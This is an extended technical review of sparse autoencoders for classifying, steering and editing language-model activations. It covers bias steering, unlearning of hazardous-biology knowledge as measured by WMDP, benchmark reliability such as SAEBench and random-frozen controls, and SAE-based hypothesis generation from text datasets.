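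### What ablation leaves behind

Absorption and splitting both make it easy to ablate a concept's latent without removing the concept. In a simple example of absorption, a model's activations have one entry for "female" and one for "acting", and the word "actress" has the activation (3, 3). A "female" latent in the direction (1, 0) and an "acting" latent in the direction (0, 1) could together represent this activation, but an SAE with absorption instead uses a single "actress" latent in the direction (0.71, 0.71), at a strength of 4.24.

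The "female" latent is then inactive on "actress", so ablating it leaves the activation at (3, 3), and a later layer can still read gender from the first entry. Ablating the "actress" latent too would remove the acting information along with gender. Linear erasure along (1, 0) gives (0, 3) whichever latents were active, because it works on the activation itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues note more generally that an inactive latent does not mean the information is absent.

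SHIFT is only partly protected from this problem. Its first step finds latents by their effect on the classifier, so an influential "actress" latent would be found even if its label did not mention gender. But in a task about professions, a human judge would probably consider the latent relevant and keep it, and the gender information would remain.

Splitting causes a different kind of omission, because a large dictionary may have separate latents for "she", women's first names, motherhood and women's colleges, and the user has to find all of them. This may be partly why SHIFT required ablating 55 latents, although some of those repeat the same information in different layers. The reconstruction error can also contain some of the unwanted information. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and users can't inspect it latent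 by latent.

Edits can also remove too much, because one latent may respond to several concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) proposes partially suppressing an activation, only to the extent that its strength is typical of the unwanted concept. In tests that included a DeepSeek model, removing concepts through SAE latents was more selective than removing them through the model's own neurons. Like the SHIFT results, this is evidence for using latents over neurons, but it does not show how latents compare with erasing a direction.

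### Steering against social bias

In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with 29 latents related to social bias and politics. They chose the latents from a dictionary of 34 million and steered with each one by addition. They measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions that tests for nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. They also ran two tests of general knowledge to see whether steering made the model less capable.

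Steering strengths ran from −20 to 20 on a scale specific to the study. Accuracy on general knowledge fell relatively little between −5 and 5 with any of the 29 latents, but fell sharply outside that range. Responses also drifted off topic. For example, with a "gender bias awareness" latent at 12, the model responded to a request to complete a sentence about a nurse with a rambling answer about men in elementary teaching.

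The best result came from a latent for "multiple perspectives and balance". At a strength of 5, it reduced the overall BBQ bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without lowering accuracy on the questions. A "neutrality and impartiality" latent also reduced bias in all nine categories, but slightly lowered accuracy.

Other latents had effects one would not expect from their labels. Increasing the "gender bias awareness" latent from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The label correctly described the topic of the texts that activated the latent, but one cannot tell from the topic whether increasing the latent will raise or lower bias. On questions about immigration, a "pro-life" latent had a larger effect (21.6 points) than a latent for immigrants taking jobs (3.9 points).

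A prompt might have had fewer side effects than steering. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) reports a small comparison with prompts that told the model to hold various views on abortion. The changes below are in percentage points, either from the lowest to the highest steering strength or from a prompt supporting abortion rights to the corresponding prompt opposing abortion.

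| Change | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Pro-life" latent, −5 to 5 | +50 | +22 |
| "Generally" for, to "generally" against | +70 | +35 |
| "Strongly" for, to "strongly" against | +55 | +8 |

Relative to their effect on abortion, the "generally" prompts affected answers about immigration about as much as the latent did. The "strongly" prompts were much more precise, which suggests that a user who tried several prompts could have done better than with the latent. This evidence is weak because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question and compared few prompts. They also steered both the user's question and the reply, and did not test difference-in-means.

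### Keeping regular expressions out of code

Adam Karvonen and colleagues found a case in which SAEs beat the baselines on a problem a company already had. Benchify, a start-up, used a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to look for bugs. The model kept using regular expressions, compact patterns for matching text, even though its tests raised fewer false alarms when it used ordinary string functions. The company had tried better prompts and asked a second model to rewrite the code, but neither solved the problem. Changing the long prompt to forbid regular expressions made the model break other instructions.

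Tilde Research's solution, published as a case study, uses SAE latents that respond to regular expressions. The system intervenes only when such a latent is active, removing the activation's component along that latent's direction. Karvonen and colleagues found that this worked better than detection and steering along directions from supervised probes, which they trained on their own datasets.

The edit's advantage over prompting probably comes partly from the condition, since a prompt affects every token and the edit affects only a few. If the probes were applied under the same condition, it cannot explain the edit's advantage over them. That advantage would then come from the dictionary or from weaknesses in the probes' training data.

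In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks wrote that this, if true, would be a milestone because it would be the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice. He also explained why it may not generalise. Good training data for a regular-expression probe seemed to him annoying but not impossible to collect, and he put the chance that the researchers had just been unlucky with their data at about 30%. He also guessed that larger models would follow the long prompt without help.

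Other critics asked why Benchify could not generate code, check it automatically for regular expressions and try again. If 10% of outputs break the rule against them, this takes 1.11 attempts on average (1/0.9). The number of attempts becomes a serious problem only with many such rules, rising to about 8.2 with 20 independent ones (1/0.9²⁰). Karvonen's team had not tried this baseline and agreed that it might work well. Benchify had not put the SAE system into production. In a related exchange with Marks, a member of the DeepMind team said that, apart from those in discovery, the few practical successes of SAEs in general were "pretty niche and contrived".

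Steering of this kind may be more useful for faults that software cannot check automatically, such as a condescending tone. Retrying would then require a second model to judge the output, and supervised probes would require someone to label examples.

### Unlearning hazardous biology

Unlearning means removing knowledge or abilities from a model while preserving the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried it on two small Gemma chat models. Their main test used the 1,273 four-option biology questions in the WMDP benchmark, which are a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. One of the models answered 44% correctly. To filter out lucky guesses, the researchers kept only the 172 questions that the model got right in all 24 orders of the options.

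They first examined a single latent that responds to text about evolution and natural selection. Ablating it had no noticeable effect on a question about bats and antibiotic resistance, and the model still assigned a probability above 0.99 to the correct answer, A. They then clamped the latent to negative values wherever it was active. The probability of A began to fall between about −10 and −15, and by −20 the model assigned a probability above 0.99 to C. Performance on unrelated questions did not drop until the value went below −30.

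A model that had lost the knowledge would presumably guess, but this one assigned nearly all its probability to a wrong answer. The edit seems to have pushed the model towards another answer rather than deleted the fact. Ablation may have failed because other latents carried the same information, through splitting or absorption, but Farrell and colleagues did not test this.

For the full benchmark, they discarded latents that were active on more than about 1% of tokens in ordinary Wikipedia text, then selected those most often active in text on hazardous biology. They compared the result with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text and preserve them elsewhere. With 10 to 20 latents, the SAE method removed about as much knowledge as RMU. It did more damage to answers on subjects such as history and geography,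 but appeared to do less damage to prediction of ordinary web text.

Farrell and colleagues also separated the SAE's two functions, detecting the topic and supplying a direction, by keeping the original latents as detectors but replacing each direction with that of a random latent. In Gemma-2-2B, unlearning became much weaker and the side effects grew, so the directions mattered. In the older Gemma-2B, random directions worked as well as the real ones, so the SAE was useful only for detecting biology, and almost any large disturbance was then enough for unlearning.

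### Adding a gate or changing the weights

If a latent for viruses is active on only two words of a long, harmless history of medicine, the method of Farrell and colleagues would still edit both. Several later methods therefore intervene more selectively. Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, measure how much of an input activates the chosen latents and clamp them only if the share is high enough. They report a better balance between forgetting and general ability than fine-tuning methods achieve. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) likewise reports that conditional clamping retains safe knowledge better than either RMU or the original SAE method.

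All three studies use much the same kind of dictionary, so the improvement must come largely from the gate and from better selection of latents. The same kind of gate could use a linear probe instead, and testing this would show how much the SAE adds.

These edits also leave the knowledge in the weights. They can protect a model that people use through a company's servers, but anyone with a copy of the weights can switch them off. CRISP, which Ashuach and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2026, avoids this by fine-tuning the model. It uses SAEs to find latents associated with the unwanted knowledge and trains a small set of weights to suppress them, after which the model runs without an SAE. Because RMU also relies on fine-tuning, comparing it with CRISP gives better evidence about the choice of what to suppress than comparing it with clamping would.

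Companies may also want to remove an artist's style or a type of object from an image generator. Diffusion models create an image by removing noise in many steps. In 2025, Cywiński and Deja trained SAEs on the activations at those steps, used examples of each unwanted concept to find its latents, and gave those latents negative strengths during generation. Their method, SAeUron, had state-of-the-art results on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing styles and objects. It doesn't fine-tune the image model or use a separate gate, so its results depend more on the SAE than those of the language-model methods do. But the same examples could also provide a difference-in-means direction, which is the baseline SAeUron needs to beat.

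*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) uses the SAE to check whether a prompt contains an unwanted concept before erasing anything. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses an SAE to change how an image generator depicts people at work. It trains the SAE on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, using about 257,000 biographies from Bias in Bios. It then extracts a separate gender direction for each of 28 professions, because some professions in the data are overwhelmingly male and others female.

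## Choosing a dictionary and checking that it learned something

Anyone who wants to classify, steer or edit with an SAE first has to choose one. Public sets offer hundreds, which differ in variant, width (the number of latents), L0, layer and training data. A poor choice can make a sound method look useless. An SAE that has learned little can also look good, because several popular scores stay fairly high even when part of the SAE is random.

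### The eight SAEBench scores

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven variants on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, and gave each SAE eight scores. The benchmark suite has become the standard way to compare dictionaries.

| Score | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces the model's activations with reconstructions and checks how well it still predicts text |
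| Automatic labelling | Has a language model label a latent, then use the label to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Classifies text with one, two or five latents |
| Absorption | Looks for first-letter latents that miss some words while other latents fill in |
| RAVEL | Tries to change one fact about a city, such as its country, and leave its language alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Repairs a biased classifier by ablating latents, as in SHIFT |
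| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Ablates the latents for one class and checks that only that class's classifier gets worse |
| Unlearning | Clamps biology latents and checks what the model forgets |

The first score compares three prediction losses: H with the real activations, H* with reconstructions and H₀ with zeros.

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

If these losses are 2, 2.5 and 12, the score is 9.5/10, or 0.95. This is less impressive than it sounds, because zeroing a whole layer damages the model so badly that almost any replacement would score well by comparison.

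Developers of new variants have mostly competed on reconstruction at a given L0, but Karvonen and colleagues found that this predicts the other scores poorly. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK, a version of TopK that applies its limit across a batch of tokens instead of to each one, had the best reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven variants on reconstruction but had the best results on five of the eight scores.

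Two SAE reconstructions can have the same overall error and still lose different information. One might distort the part of the activation that carries sentiment, and the other the part that carries the language of the text. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves that this can happen even when the SAEs are equally sparse. Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 small that distorted the predictions of linear probes about 11% less than ordinary SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error. In a test on a Pythia model, though, the method did not improve probes that used a few latents.

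### Variant, L0, width, layer and data

For classification, the choice of variant seems to matter little. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE variants from the SAEBench collection, each with about 16,000 latents, from the original ReLU SAE of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024. For each variant, they averaged the test AUROC of 16-latent probes over their tasks and kept the result for the best L0. Newer variants did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and the scatter was much larger than the improvement. Newer variants may have given a small gain in harder conditions, such as scarce labels.

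Sparser dictionaries (those with a lower L0) are often easier for people to read, while denser ones reconstruct more and suffer less from absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. The probing results described earlier suggest a higher L0 for a user who has labelled examples and only wants a good classifier.

Width also helps some tasks and hurts others. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and label scores generally improved. Absorption got worse, and so did SCR for most variants, probably because splitting spread each concept over more latents. A narrow dictionary is therefore a sensible first choice for ablation, and a wide one for finding a rare or very specific concept.

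SAEBench's main tests use one layer per model, so they don't help a user choose a layer. The later *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests two layers of Gemma-2-2B. Moving from layer 12 to layer 19 raised the accuracy of a one-latent BatchTopK probe from 0.72 to 0.81 but lowered the score on RAVEL, which tests concept editing, from 0.72 to 0.51. Because the layer that is better for detecting a concept can be much worse for editing it, a user should compare layers on the intended task, with validation data.

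Both the type and the amount of training data matter. The earlier results on bioweapons and harmful requests favour SAEs trained on text in the same format as the user's own. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was usually close to the full-data level by 25 million tokens. One-latent probes came close to their full-data results at all three smaller amounts, and label scores sometimes fell as the data increased.

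The individual latents took much longer to stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both cases. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents met this standard with 5 million training tokens and 29% with 50 million. In one ReLU pair with moderate similarity, the latent trained on less data was labeled as cancer and other medical topics, and its partner as mathematical expressions and code.

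Even 29% may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the paired features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which is extremely unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random weights.

### Does less absorption help users?

Matryoshka SAEs have the best case for being a real improvement, because nesting discourages absorption. The smallest nested dictionary has too few latents to give every word that starts with S its own, so its general "starts with S" latent has to be active on "short" for that dictionary to reconstruct the word well.

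The SAEBench results fit this account. Absorption worsened with width in every variant, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs led by 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. They had no such lead on SCR in Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the smaller model representing the tested concepts less well.

It is much less certain whether users benefit. The absorption score covers first letters, which few people need an SAE to detect. The classification comparison included Matryoshka among its eight variants and found no significant gain from newer designs. That comparison might understate the benefit, because a probe on 16 latents can use the "short" latent as well as the general one. Absorption should do more harm to someone who monitors a single latent, or who ablates one and expects that to remove the concept. SCR was meant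 to test ablation, but it turned out to be one of the least trustworthy scores in the suite.

### Noise in the benchmarks

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, later audited six of its scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds, so any variation in the results was noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five results, two single runs must differ by about 3.93 × s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

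| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 tasks, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automatic labelling | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The top row uses the tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, which the SAEBench team added after publication. Using 113 tasks instead of five datasets and a better method for fitting the probes made the score far steadier. TPP at 50 latents is so noisy that the smallest difference it can reliably detect is nearly as large as the score itself.

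A score can be steady and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known concepts. Probing accuracy rose with the share of true structure an SAE had recovered (a rank correlation of 0.76 for single concepts and four latents). The ten-latent TPP score had no relationship with that share. With 500 latents ablated, SAEs that had recovered more of the true structure tended to get lower SCR scores (a correlation of −0.64). Even with ten latents, a perfect dictionary made from the true concepts got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

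On a real model, SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin recommends dropping both scores. Doing so would remove half of the evidence for the large Matryoshka lead, although Chanin did not audit the absorption score.

Choosing between similar SAEs is even harder. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs with three seeds each and computed 34 scores. Only seven scores distinguished the designs with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different design scored best with each seed. Someone who tunes an SAE by running SAEBench once per setting is therefore choosing based on random variation between seeds for much of the suite.

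### Freezing parts of the SAE at random

If a score reflects what an SAE has learned, an SAE that could not learn properly should get a much lower one. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by fixing parts of the SAE at random values and training the rest as usual:

- In the frozen decoder version, every latent keeps a random direction. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
- In the frozen encoder version, each latent responds to a random direction in the activation. Training can adjust only its threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction.
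- In the soft-frozen decoder version, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Probe, one latent | Probe, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
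| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The study's abstract states that the random baselines match trained SAEs, but the scores it gives come from two different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for trained SAEs, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72. No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every measure. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-latent probing and RAVEL, and in all 30 on variance explained.

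The right control also depends on which half of the SAE a task uses. A probe reads latent strengths, which come from the encoder. The frozen-decoder SAE can still train its encoder, so its good probing score is not very surprising. The fair control for detection is the frozen-encoder SAE, and the trained SAE clearly outperforms it, especially with five latents. Trained latents also had higher label scores, averaging 0.90, while only about 30% of the frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7.

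The soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u is at right angles to r and training can choose it freely. If u points along a real concept, the latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that concept. A random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically manage about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of landing within the 0.8 limit of any given concept, which is true, but a latent can be useful without getting that close. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With directions fully frozen from the same kind of random start, it was 0.56.

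Even after these objections, the result is awkward for SAE research. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so a single latent from a random encoder closes about 60% of the gap between guessing and the trained score. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with any label by chance. A one-latent accuracy of 0.65 is therefore not evidence that a dictionary contains the concept, even if the latent has a plausible label.

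Korznikov and colleagues describe the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs. Chanin does not dispute it and cites it as one of several benchmark failures. But the audit with artificial concepts partly answers this criticism, because a score that is too high for random SAEs can still rank trained ones roughly correctly.

### Random transformers and repeated runs

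Another control keeps the SAE intact and randomises the language model. Heap and colleagues used it in the 2025 study mentioned earlier, which found similar label scores for random and trained networks. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but it still turns different words into different vectors, so an SAE can find a latent for "bank" that earns a good label score. Such a latent describes the text without showing what the model learned. That may be fine for sorting documents, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain the model's behaviour.

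Repeating the training run with a different random seed tests how much the latents depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations of Llama-3-8B with different seeds and found that only about 30% of latents had a match in another run. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites this result alongside later work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unmatched latents largely span the same subspaces from run to run. Two dictionaries may therefore represent the same information with different latents. This would hardly affect a classifier with access to many latents, but a claim that the model has a particular concept, based on one latent from one run, needs support from a second run.

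### One direction that hides the errors

Delisle and Tan found that, in several models, the most important latents were less likely than randomly chosen ones to reappear in another run. They measured a latent's importance by how much ablating it worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

The cause is a quirk of transformers called massive activations, a few enormous values that appear at certain tokens and depend little on what the text is about. They can stretch the activations so far in one direction that this direction, the first principal component, accounts for nearly all the variance. If w is its share, the unexplained part of the variance, U, splits up as

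U(total) = w × U(first component) + (1 − w) × U(everything else)

In GPT-2, the first component accounts for 97% of the variance (w = 0.97). The SAE reconstructs that component almost perfectly and leaves about 14% of the other variance unexplained, so the unexplained share of the total is 0.03 × 0.14, or about 0.004. A developer would report 99.6% of variance explained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the reported figure was 99.96%, although a third of the variance outside the first component was unexplained.

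The unstable latents have the same cause. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation to reconstruct is (10, 0). One latent with that direction can reconstruct it at a strength of 10. So can two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at 6.25, because their second entries cancel. Many other pairs would work too, and TopK training doesn't favor any of them, so different runs learn different pairs. Ablating the first latent of the pair leaves (5, −3.75). The second entry is no longer canceled, so the model receives a large value that never normally occurs there, which makes the latent look extremely important.

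An L1 penalty favours the single latent, since 10 is less than 12.5. When a small L1 penalty was added to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the first component before training and add it back to the reconstruction. For an existing SAE, it is enough to exclude from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine similarity with that component is 0.01 or more. In GPT-2, this raised the share of recurring latents to 77.5%.

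How much this matters depends on the model and the task. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the source of many results on SAEs, do not have the ranking problem. Leaving out the first component hardly changes the error for the released Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries. It roughly doubles the unexplained share for Gemma Scope 2, and multiplies that share by about 99 for Qwen-Scope unless the user first discards the extreme activations. The remedy changes average classification accuracy by less than a point in every model, but it can make a larger difference when choosing latents for an intervention. When the task was to switch Pythia-1.4B's preference between "is" and "are", interventions on the original top 50 latents never succeeded, while interventions using the corrected ranking succeeded 32% of the time.

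### Searching for the latents one input at a time

When a dictionary fails these checks, the problem could be its one-step encoder rather than its directions. In the toy example from the first section, the activation (3.1, 3.9) matched "legal prose" at 3.1 and "Korean text" at 3.9, and only a high threshold kept those latents inactive. A method with more than one step can first subtract the HTTP latent's contribution of (2.99, 3.98) and then compare the other two latents with the remainder, about (0.11, −0.08), which barely matches either of them.

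Per-input sparse coding makes this kind of search for every activation x separately, by looking for the strengths f that minimise

½‖x − D f‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The search starts from zero and alternates between reducing the error and shrinking small strengths to zero. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used it in the experiment described earlier, where the SAE's directions were the larger fault. Starting the search from the SAE's own latents did not make up for those directions.

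They then learned the dictionary by the classical method, which alternates between searching for strengths and adjusting directions. On artificial data with up to about 500 concepts, this method beat linear probes on new combinations of concepts. With thousands of concepts, it too learned mostly wrong directions. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a linear probe on raw activations. It beat the SAE on all eight, but a gain of 0.2 points over the linear probe would rarely justify running a search for every token. The method should have its largest advantage on new combinations of concepts, but these datasets don't deliberately withhold any combinations to test that.

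### Which checks to run first

The checks differ greatly in cost, and some matter only for certain claims. This order puts the cheap ones first:

1. Measure how much of the variance lies along the first principal component. This takes a sample of activations and no training. If the share is above about 90%, recompute the reconstruction score without that component and leave the latents aligned with it out of any ranking by ablation.
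2. Score the dictionary on the actual task with several random seeds, and work out the smallest reliable difference before comparing it with another dictionary. If a general benchmark has to stand in for the task, the 113-task probing score is the best supported.
3. Train a frozen control with the same width, L0 and data. Use a frozen encoder if the job is detection and a frozen decoder if it is steering. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor for 500 million tokens. The results on training data suggest that a tenth of that would often do, provided that the trained SAE in the comparison gets the same reduced budget.
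4. Train a second SAE from a different seed if anything depends on individual latents, for example a published claim about one or a monitor that watches one. Check that the latent has a close match, and that the match is active on the same texts.
5. Train an SAE on a randomly initialised copy of the language model if the claim is about what the model has learned. A user who only wants to sort or search text can skip this.

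## Finding unknown patterns and faults in datasets

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding unknown concepts, as when an editor wants to know why people click on some headlines and not others. The editor is studying the texts, not the model, so any model that represents the texts well will work.

### From headlines to hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) presents a method called HypotheSAEs. One of its examples uses data from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. Each data point is a pair of headlines, labelled by which one had the higher click rate. There were about 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for validation and 4,400 for the final test.

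The method has five steps:

1. Embed the texts. An OpenAI model turns each headline into a single vector of 1,536 numbers, so there is no need to choose a token or pool over several.
2. Train an SAE on these vectors. It can be small, with roughly a thousand latents, because it has to cover only the topics and styles in this dataset.
3. Select latents that predict the outcome. For each pair, subtract one headline's latent strengths from the other's. Then fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to predict the winner, and adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents have nonzero weights.
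4. Describe each selected latent. GPT-4o sees ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and names the difference. The researchers generate three descriptions and keep the one that best separates 200 strong and weak examples.
5. Test the descriptions on held-out data. GPT-4o-mini reads the unused headlines and marks which of them fit each description. A regression on all 20 descriptions then shows which ones predict clicks when the others are taken into account.

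The selection in step 3 is necessary because most latents are unrelated to the outcome. A dictionary that Movva and colleagues trained on US congressional speeches includes latents for the national debt, North Dakota and people named Katie or Kathryn.

The last step tests the description and not the latent, so a predictive latent with a bad label will fail. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power a label can lose. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a concept, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

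S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the two shares of texts in which the concept is absent and the latent is inactive)

Suppose a latent has an S of 0.20, and both the latent and its described concept occur in 5% of texts. If precision and recall are both 0.9, δ is 0.1/0.95, about 0.105, so the description must have an S of at least 0.095. If they are both 0.7, δ is about 0.32, so the lower bound is negative and the guarantee is no use. The significant headline hypotheses had values of S between 0.09 and 0.26, so the theorem would be useful only for very accurate labels. In practice, the evidence comes from the held-out test.

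### More patterns for less money

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods on headlines, Yelp restaurant reviews and speeches from the 2005–07 Congress. BERTopic is a topic model that groups similar embeddings and names each group. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its units and refine the descriptions. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses directly. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and the middle columns show how many were statistically significant on held-out data.

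| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Time on Congress | Cost on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 10 hours | $11.02 |

The costs use January 2025 prices. NLParam and HypoGeniC had to annotate every training example with a language model, so they were run on only 20,000 of the 114,000 speeches. Skipping the comparison of candidate labels cut the cost of HypotheSAEs to $0.15, and the method still did better than BERTopic.

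The methods differ much less in predictive performance. On headlines, all 20 hypotheses together gave an AUROC of 0.69 for HypotheSAEs, 0.66 for NLParam, 0.65 for HypoGeniC and 0.62 for BERTopic. On Yelp, HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, although some of its hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall experience, nearly restate the rating. The SAE's main advantage is therefore that it finds more distinct patterns. This raises its count of significant hypotheses, because two versions of the same idea are less likely to both be significant in a joint regression.

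Some of the patterns were new even on datasets that other researchers had studied closely. Headlines that referred to being surprised or shocked got more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question got fewer. All 15 significant hypotheses stayed significant after the researchers controlled for five from an earlier study that used a language model. For the Congress dataset, an older study had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. Those phrases alone predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.74. One of the old phrases was "oil companies", which doesn't show whether the speaker was for or against them. The corresponding hypothesis was that the speaker criticizes them. But the method proposed 100 hypotheses to get those 33, a much lower success rate than the 15 out of 20 for headlines.

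The language-model baselines were fairly weak by current standards. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to propose its hypotheses. A stronger model that can read thousands of examples at once, or write code to count patterns in the whole dataset, would be harder to beat.

### Chance findings and false causes

If a researcher tested 65,536 irrelevant latents separately at the usual 5% level, about 3,300 would pass by chance. HypotheSAEs reduces this problem by choosing 20 latents on one part of the data and testing their descriptions on another. It corrects for the 20 tests by requiring a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead keeps many hypotheses and uses statistical tests suited to checking many at once.

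A held-out test works only if the held-out data are new. Upworthy sometimes used the same headline in several experiments, so splitting the data by experiment would have put some headlines in both the training and held-out sets. Movva and colleagues made sure that no headline appeared in both.

A pattern that holds up on new data can still be misinterpreted. One of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled the Senate in those years, and the majority party manages its schedule, so the phrase probably reflects Republicans' majority status more than their beliefs. More speeches from the same Congress would not reveal this, but speeches from a period of Democratic control might.

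The headline data are better in this respect because Upworthy assigned headlines at random. The data can therefore show that one headline caused more clicks than another, but not which of the many differences between them was responsible. To test the effect of surprise, an editor would have to write pairs of headlines that differ in little else.

Averages can also hide a pattern. Suppose a concept is 20 points more common among Republicans in speeches about defence and 20 points more common among Democrats in speeches about health. If there are equal numbers of speeches on each topic, the overall difference is zero and step 3 would discard the latent. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes step 3 to account for background variables that the researcher supplies. This change is easy to make because the latents are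 already fixed and any statistical model can select among them.

### Comparing collections of text

HypotheSAEs trains a new SAE for each dataset and needs an outcome to predict. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) presents a method that avoids both requirements by using an existing SAE. It runs each text through Llama-3.3-70B and encodes the activations with a 65,536-latent SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire. It then max-pools the latents to produce an "SAE embedding", a vector in which nearly every entry has a label.

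To compare two datasets, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of texts in each that activate a given latent, then subtract one share from the other. If a latent is active on 60% of one chatbot's responses and 15% of another's, the difference is 45 percentage points. A language model relabels the 200 latents with the largest differences and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses, which a judge model then checks against the texts. When they compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models of the time on 1,000 prompts, they found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often.

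The baseline had a language model read corresponding responses, list the differences and then summarise or group them. Its hypotheses had smaller differences in frequency on average than the SAE's, and it cost two to eight times as much. The SAE saves the most when the user has many models to compare, since they can compute the embeddings once and reuse them.

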